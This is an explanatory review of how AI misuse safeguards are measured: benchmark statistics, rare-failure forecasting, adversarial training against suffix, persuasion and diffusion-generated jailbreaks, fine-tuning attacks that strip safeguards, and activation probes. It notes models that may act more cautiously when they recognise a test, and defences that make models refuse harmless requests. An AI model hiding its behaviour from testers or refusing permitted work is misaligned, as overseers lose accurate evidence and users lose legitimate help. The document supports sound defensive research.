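AdvBench has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on average once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000, the unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as the safe one to pass all 520. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should then, after a clean result, put the chance that it is unsafe at about 44%, so the test has barely helped. If the failure rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio would be 0.07, and the same result would lower the chance from 50% to about 7%.

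Kaur runs the formula backwards to find how many independent prompts, all without a failure, a developer would need:

| What the clean result must achieve | Unsafe model fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
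| Give an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, should ask for the hundredfold cut.

A test needs proportionally more prompts as failures become rarer, so at some point it becomes too large to run. Kaur sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 independent prompts. A test of that size can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Below this rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

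The argument is sound, but the cut-off is approximate. Programs can send far more than 100,000 prompts, though making them independent is harder. The cut-off also depends on which hypotheses are compared. If the alternative to an unsafe model were one that never failed, instead of one that failed half as often, every requirement in the first three rows would fall by about half. A stricter grader, which counts borderline answers as failures, would raise the failure rate and could make a category of harm testable again. Kaur doesn't claim that help with any particular weapon falls below the cut-off, since nobody has reliable figures for those rates.

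The main weakness of the analysis is that a developer needs to know roughly how often an unsafe model would fail in order to choose a column of the table, and the test was meant to find out how often the model fails. It is better for the developer to choose a column by deciding how rare failures must be to be acceptable. For a biological weapon, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is surely too high.

Kaur also applied the formulas to eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing, but none is large enough to keep the chance that low for a model that fails 1 in 1,000 times. Such a model would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

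Comparing the failure rates of two models takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. Small differences between models on such benchmarks therefore mean very little.

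The audit is narrower than its name suggests, because it uses only the size of each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates, drawing on the few published estimates. One of the eight suites, XSTest, measures over-refusal, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges all this and describes the mathematics as elementary. The paper has one author and no journal has reviewed it, but this matters less than it would for an experiment because readers can check the arithmetic.

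Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is 1.4 times as informative as one observed failure. This contradicts the common view that a single failure always outweighs a clean result. But at that rate an unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is the safer of the two models being compared. A single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 375. For misuse, though, a failure that testers can reproduce matters however low the rate, because attackers can repeat it.

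### Counting the trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are seldom independent because people usually write them by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for correlation between results within a family of prompts by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. The upper limit after a clean result would then rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats using the effective sample size as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes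 the correlation directly.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled answers to each. The model gave at least one harmful answer to four of the prompts. This puts the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer between 0.33% and 3.09%. But a user receives one answer and would want to know the share of answers that are harmful. Nobody can calculate that share from the report, because it doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

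Counting each prompt as a separate trial is most misleading when attacks are adaptive. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last refusal, the campaign counts as one trial, because every prompt depends on the ones before it and the campaign succeeds or fails as a whole. A second trial requires a different attacker who knows nothing of the first attempt.

If each active participant counts as one trial, the thousands of hours in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty amount to 183 trials with no successes, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the success rate. If a thousand equally skilled people had tried, as many as 16 might have succeeded. The later public trial used a different version of the system and different questions, but it had one or two successes among 339 people, a rate of 0.3% to 0.6%, which is well below the bounty's upper limit.

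### Checking that the test could have found a failure

A campaign counts as only one trial, but it can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Kaur asks how often a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptably safe one. Suppose the figures are 0.9 and 0.1. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to lower the odds by the same factor.

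Now suppose the attackers still break unsafe models with probability 0.9, but break safe ones with probability 0.85. A failed campaign then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five failures in a row cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 7.6, which is less than a single failure did in the other case. For a red team's failure to be informative, the team must therefore succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones, and a high success rate alone isn't enough.

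Kaur invented these figures to show how the formula behaves, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a positive control. In a laboratory, this is a sample known to contain the substance a test is meant to detect, so that a negative result on other samples can be trusted. For a red team, it is a model known to give the harmful help. Kaur observes that developers often build such models but almost never publish how the red team did against them. Anthropic came close to such a control when it reran the bounty's queries on a model without safeguards and found a 16% success rate. The success rate against safe models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is safe.

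A positive control also catches faults in the testing software. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe faults in their own test of five safety benchmarks, in which they reworded the questions to see whether two models' scores would change. For two of the benchmarks, one type of rewording never reached the scoring code, so the questions were always identical to the originals. A check at another point in the program had suggested that this happened in fewer than 2% of cases. Their repair then introduced a new fault that made the measured effect of some rewordings exactly zero, which would have made the models look stable.

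This was one case study with two small models, and it didn't involve jailbreaks. But a red-teaming program that failed to deliver its attacks would also produce a clean result. FAR.AI's leaderboard is partly protected against this problem, because its successful attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that the attacks and the grading worked in general. The attacks may still have been too weak to find a weakness in a better-defended model.

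Even a good control may mislead if the tested model can recognise a test and behaves more cautiously during it. Such a model would be harder to break than the reference model, and Kaur notes that its clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Counting failures among random prompts is impractical when failures are rare. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a tester who wants to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million needs about ten million samples. The paper proposes sampling more heavily from the kinds of input that tend to cause failures, then correcting for the oversampling. If a kind of prompt appears in the test a hundred times as often as in the original collection, each failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

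Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a related, staged approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate variations on them, and repeat until they reach the behaviour they are looking for. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, an event that takes four stages to reach has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers.

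Ordinary automated red teaming also searches for the worst prompts, but it doesn't track how unlikely they were. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability. The drawback of tracking is that the probability applies only to the collection the prompts came from. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

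*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct attempt to get past the limit on sample size, by using a forecast. A model's answers vary when someone repeats the same question, so a jailbreak that fails today might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Even when every prompt in a test fails, the elicitation probabilities show how likely each one was to succeed, which the clean result alone does not.

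The researchers then look at how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For the highest scores, they assume that a straight line relates the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

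Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. A straight line means that every further tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5 again, so one prompt in 10,000 is forecast to have a probability of at least 0.046, and one in 100,000 at least 0.13. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and found none that worked more than 1% of the time would therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that works about one time in eight.

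Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on Anthropic's models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Of the researchers' forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must account for much of the average error. When the researchers predicted the result for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

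The direction of the errors matters more for safety, because a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low will underestimate the danger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence, because they could calculate it without generating any answers. But a model can give away the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with a single model, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

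They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from n prompts, each tried once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the overall chance is 86%.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adjust their prompts in response to the model, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expected the line to extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would have been too expensive.

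A later test was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to prompts from real chatbot users that the source dataset marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open-weight models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, though the second set was only about eight times larger.

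Schwarzer and Niekum say a forecast will be accurate only if the highest scores continue to follow a straight line and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be most dangerous. They illustrate the second condition with a kind of prompt that turns up once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a service that handles ten billion would receive about a hundred. If these rare prompts work differently from common ones, the common prompts' scores can't be used to predict theirs, however well the line fits.

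An attacker who adapts to the defence is trying to produce this sort of prompt. The forecast may therefore be useful for accidents and for careless or unskilled misuse, where future prompts resemble current ones, but it offers much less assurance against a new jailbreak. However, offensive words are very different from weapons instructions, and the eleven models had none of the classifiers that protect a commercial service, so the size of the errors may be different in those settings.

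Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst results do fall on the line predicted from a small test. They tried this on a game in which the model must keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

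The researchers warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for this by sampling longer answers. The training also needs a large set of prompts like those the model will receive in use. A developer can collect these from past traffic, but that won't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

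## Training a model against attacks, and what that shows

Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model to make its failures easier to predict, but developers more often train models to fail less. The main technique is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model and then train it to refuse the requests that got through. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an important defence against misuse. Developers can also report how often attacks worked before and after the training. A large drop looks like assurance, but its value as evidence depends on whether the attacks in the test were also in the training.

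### An inner search and an outer update

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it. It consists of two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to find the change to an input that does the most harm. The outer problem is to adjust the model so that this worst change does as little harm as possible. In symbols, the developer tries to

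minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a harmful request, y is the harmful answer to it, δ is a change to the request, and Δ is the set of changes the search may make. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model is likely to give the harmful answer. For language models, researchers often use

L = log P(harmful answer) − log P(refusal),

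where both probabilities are for the altered request.

Suppose a model responds to a plain request with the harmful answer with probability 0.001 and a refusal with probability 0.5, so L is about −6.2. (Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller.) A training round starts with the inner search, which alters the request but not the model until, say, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05 and L has risen to 1.4. The outer update then keeps the altered request fixed and changes the model's parameters slightly to lower L. After many such updates, the same altered request might give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4, and L would be −3.0.

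A model that refused everything would also have a low L. Developers therefore add a second term to the loss that penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary conversations.

Each round needs a new search, because the worst change for the old parameters may not be the worst for the new ones. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tried generating all the attacks in advance against the original model. After training on these, Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave in to at least one of their test attacks on 52.5% of harmful requests, compared with 25% when they generated new attacks during training.

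The formula uses the maximum loss, but a real search returns only the worst change it found before it stopped. A worse change may therefore exist even when the training loss is low. Provable robustness is meant to rule this out.

### Altering the words or altering the numbers

Searches for attacks differ mainly in what they alter. R2D2, a method from 2024, alters text. A program looks for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when placed after a request. Words can't be changed gradually, so the program has to try a great many substitutions, and training one model with seven billion parameters took 16 hours on eight graphics processors.

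Other methods alter numbers inside the model instead of searching through text. A model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Such numbers can change by any amount, and calculus gives the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the search takes much less computation. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings, while latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations, which are the numbers that the model calculates in its later layers.

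These searches take less compute, but most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, so part of the training uses attacks that nobody could type. The searches also stay close to the original request, so they can miss persuasive rewordings, which may be far from it. Dékány and colleagues therefore propose MixAT, which starts from persuasive rewordings for about half of its training and alters their embeddings.

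Dékány and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model that complies with most harmful requests unless trained not to. In the table, the suffix attack is the kind R2D2 trains on, and the persuasion attack is the kind of rewording MixAT starts from. The last column shows how many of XSTest's 250 harmless requests the model answered. Many of these requests sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a computer process.

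| Training | What the search alters | Estimated cost | Suffix attack succeeds | Persuasion attack succeeds | At least one of seven attacks succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | Text (suffixes) | $192 | 0% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasion only | Text (rewordings) | $9 | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94% |
| CAT | Embeddings | $20 | 12.5% | 25% | 67.5% | 50% |
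| LAT | Activations | $8 | 45% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| MixAT | Rewordings and embeddings | $11 | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74% |

Some text attacks are cheap, since another model can write all the persuasive rewordings for less than a dollar. Searching for an attack token by token is expensive. When suffix attacks, which rely on this search, made up a tenth of MixAT's training mix, the cost rose from about $11 to $80.

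R2D2 made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless requests, yet the model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, barely changed (56.2% before, 56.1% after). A developer who checked only exam-style benchmarks would have missed these refusals. MixAT cut the share of harmless requests answered by Llama 3 8B from 98% to 40%, although it appears less harmful than R2D2 in this table.

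LAT may be better than its results in the table. No LAT-trained version of Zephyr existed, so Dékány and colleagues trained their own and found it hard to tune. A second version resisted more attacks but refused over 60% of the harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, a LAT model that others had released did much better than the one the team trained.

### Attacks kept out of training

In the table, R2D2, which was trained on suffix attacks, stopped all of them, but persuasion still worked on 65% of requests. The model trained only on persuasion stopped nearly all persuasion attacks, but suffixes still worked on 55% of requests. Either model would look excellent in a test that used only the attack it had trained on. Across all seven attacks, both models failed on 77.5% of requests.

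A low loss or a low attack success rate on the training attacks shows only that the model fits its training data. Evidence of robustness comes from held-out attack families, which are kinds of attack not used in training. Suppose the school from the earlier example retrains its homework assistant to refuse the phrasing that the pupil posted in the class chat. If the assistant then refuses that phrasing, the teachers know the retraining took effect, but they have to test other kinds of phrasing to learn whether it would refuse a different attempt by another pupil.

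If testers include an attack that was used in training, the average success rate across attacks will be misleadingly low, and any comparison between methods will unfairly favour the one that trained on that attack. Writing new prompts with the same attack method doesn't fix this, because the model has already been trained on that kind of attack.

Tests of usefulness can go wrong in the same way. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Llama 3 8B trained this way got the best XSTest score of all the defended models, slightly above the original model's. The researchers discounted the result because the training data for circuit breaking had included XSTest.

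*CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against an attacker that learns by trial and error, criticises earlier methods, including R2D2 and CAT, for typically training and testing on the same family of attacks. This seems too harsh on CAT, since Hu and colleagues credit the work that introduced it with showing better resistance to text attacks, which were not used in its training.

Some held-out attacks also resemble the training attacks more than others do. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the success rate of persuasion attacks, which it had trained on, to zero. Two held-out attacks in which another model keeps rewording the request each succeeded 2.5% of the time. The suffix attack, which resembles persuasion least, succeeded 22.5% of the time. The low figures for the rewording attacks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the defence works against unfamiliar attacks. Each figure also comes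 from only 40 requests, so by the rule of three, even a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### Widening the training set

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into the inner search and too little into the requests it starts from. A model may refuse an elaborate optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. The average in the formula should cover every harmful request people might make, but in practice it covers a small fixed collection. Hu and colleagues call the average over all harmful requests the population robust risk and the average over the collection the empirical robust risk, and they attribute many simple failures to the difference between the two.

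Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), tries to narrow this gap with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work back from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The researchers gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts that might have come before. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best for each behaviour, or 1,600 in total. They then ran CAT on these prompts.

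They tested the result on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Suffix search | Rewording by another model | Many random variations | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
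| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

DAT is far ahead in the "at least one" column, but nearly all of its lead comes from the diffusion prompts, which were generated by the same method as its training prompts. The older methods had not been trained on prompts from that family. On the three families that DAT hadn't trained on, its rates of 8%, 8% and 0% are about level with those of the older methods.

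DAT's lead still has some value, because the behaviours in the test were new to the model, so it hadn't simply memorised the prompts. Diffusion prompts also transfer between models unusually well, so resisting them is useful. But the experiment doesn't show how well DAT would resist a family of attacks as unfamiliar to it as the diffusion prompts were to MixAT.

A version trained on the diffusion prompts without the inner search resisted those prompts slightly better than full DAT (23% succeeded), but random variations succeeded on 88% of requests.

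Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the average loss on diffusion prompts can be from the population average:

difference ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest size the loss can have, and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are, on average, from the real distribution of prompts that go with a harmful answer. The theorem assumes a value for ε without giving one. It also defines the real distribution as that of natural language, but an attacker can look for prompts that almost nobody would write.

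All three defences cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 66% to about 46%. Dékány and colleagues had measured 98% for the same original model, so the two teams evidently scored the test differently. Only changes within one study are therefore comparable.

*CHASE* finds that the harmless requests its model refuses are mostly fictional scenarios, role-play and questions framed as games. The paper cites an earlier survey in which 98% of jailbreak prompts found in circulation used some kind of pretence, and it presents the over-refusal as a trade-off for a stronger defence. That may be so, but it is a serious drawback for novelists. The over-refusal also suggests that the model partly learned to recognise how attacks are framed, in which case attacks framed differently ought to succeed more often.

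### When the attacker can retrain the model

With an open-weight model, an attacker can alter θ as well as x. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to this threat by making the inner problem a simulation of harmful retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes one such method, called TAR. In each round, TAR retrains the model on harmful material for several steps, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the starting parameters so that the same retraining would do less damage. TAR trains the model only against the retraining methods that its developers simulate, and the paper reports that both TAR and a second defence are susceptible to simple attacks.

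In a tamper-resistance test, researchers retrain the protected model for a stated number of steps (a step is one update of the parameters) and then measure how often it gives harmful answers. The more steps a defence withstands, the more durable it is. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. But according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

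*TamperBench* tries to settle such disagreements by testing every model with the same thorough set of attacks. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could count as a success even if it left a model that would answer anything but knew too little to be much use to a misuser. When the researchers removed the limit, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

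The researchers scored harmful answers from 0 to 1. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their worst attack, including five with defences that other researchers had built in. TAR did best among the five, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But TAR had cut the model's general ability score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Part of that fall came from answers in the wrong format. Retraining on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a well-meaning user can remove them by accident.

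Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and got much the same result. They also tuned the settings of two of the defences to resist a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used little harmful data. One defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against that attack, but no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82 against the full attack. Someone who tested only against weak attackers could therefore honestly report an impressive result, even if the defence did little to stop a determined attacker.

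Other testers have removed safeguards with even less effort. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that very little further training undid the safety behaviour of 15 language models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering the training data stands up to this kind of retraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological threats.

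Their first filter was a list of keywords, which let through more than 90% of the documents. In the stricter of two versions, the researchers discarded every document the list flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage. In the other version, a classifier read the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

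The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are close to hazardous ones. The original benchmark was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four options gave 46% correct answers. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not decline.

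O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on scientific text about the filtered topics. They did this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the largest such attack among the studies they compared. The filtered models still resisted substantially, whereas defences added after training failed much sooner. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

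This is the best durability result so far, but the attack's budget was small compared with what a misuser might spend. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $170 at the roughly $5 an hour that Dékány and colleagues estimated for each processor of that type. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000. Such an attacker would also need suitable text and some skill, so money may not be the main constraint. O'Brien and colleagues also made only four retraining runs per model, with little variation in the settings. *TamperBench* concentrated on refusals, so its 40-setting search hasn't been tried on filtered models.

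A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote another 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well when they could read the passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with the passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. That is a fair reply for these questions, which a layperson can answer by reading the passage, but it is less convincing for a novice who needs the passage explained.

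Bengio and colleagues report that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A model needs a lot of specialised knowledge for the first and hardly any for the second.

### Known attacks and new ones

The results so far can be read as encouraging. Every method in Dékány and colleagues' comparison made at least some known attacks much less effective, and the better ones did so for a few dollars. Results for commercial models are similar. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way almost always failed. Bengio and colleagues add that the success rates developers report for prompt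 injection have been falling slightly.

The results can also be read more discouragingly, as showing that each defence holds until someone tries a new attack. In May 2025, Dékány and colleagues reported that at least one of their attacks worked on 15% of requests against the version of MixAT that included suffixes, on Llama 3 8B. Nine months later, Hu and colleagues put the figure at 77%. They used different requests and a different grader, but the diffusion prompts alone account for the whole 77%, and no other attack in their test got above 4%. In the Italian study, most of the successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Newer models weren't reliably safer either. On the two attack families tested against all three models, the success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. But these are finished products with many safeguards, so we can't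 tell from the study how much adversarial training helped, if at all.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different attackers. Developers have probably already trained the model against a published jailbreak, so someone who copies one is likely to fail, but this training hinders someone who can invent a new kind of attack much less. Test results also go out of date quickly. When a family of attacks held out of training exposes a weakness, the developer's natural response is to include it in the next round of training. This makes the model safer, but the next test then needs a different family that wasn't used in training.

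## Evidence from inside the model

Red teams, benchmarks and held-out families of attacks test only how a model responds, so each new kind of attack needs a new test. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, might show how a safeguard works, which would give researchers a reason to expect it to work on inputs that nobody has tried.

Suppose the teachers could open up the school's homework assistant and see that it releases exam answers only to accounts on the staff list. They could stop inventing new phrasings and just check the list, because phrasing wouldn't affect the decision. Nobody has found such a simple rule inside a large language model. Its refusals come from billions of parameters that no person wrote, so researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards.

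Researchers use a model's internals to detect harmful requests, to explain why the model refuses, and to audit it for weaknesses. Detection is the most advanced of these uses. Google has put it into its Gemini products, and Anthropic has run it on a month of real traffic. But a detector can work without anyone understanding the model. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 studies, defines interpretation as extracting knowledge from a model to explain its behaviour in terms that people understand. A detector that only produces a probability doesn't meet this definition.

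### From activations to a blocking decision

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, a developer collects exchanges between users and the model and labels each as harmful or harmless. The developer then runs the exchanges through the model and records the activations at every token. Training finds a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful exchanges and low for harmless ones. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which works like this:

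score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each a is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is the constant. A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose training has produced the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant −1. If the activations at some token are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.4, and the probability of harm is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe would flag this token.

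A single token's score is weak grounds for blocking an answer, so Cunningham and colleagues, who added a probe to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and use a running average when the probe is in use. If the next three tokens in the example have scores of −1.2, −1.6 and −1.0, the average of the four is −0.6, the probability falls to 0.35, and the answer continues. If their scores are 1.8, 0.9 and 1.5, the average stays at 1.4 and the probe flags the exchange.

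The developer chooses the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept. When comparing classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

Another difficulty is that the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score an answer as it is generated. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would pull the probe's output towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to e^score. If one token scores −2 and another scores 2, the second gets 98% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening paragraph as harmless with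 almost no increase in training error, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange increases the error a lot.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

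### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work had not been used to train any classifier. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The exchanges were also old, so none of the attackers had adjusted to the probe.

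The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores. When the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe doesn't block exchanges on its own, so its threshold can be low. In December 2025, during a trial that recorded what the system would have refused, the probe passed about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the classifier.

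The researchers compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Compute compared with the older design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
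| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

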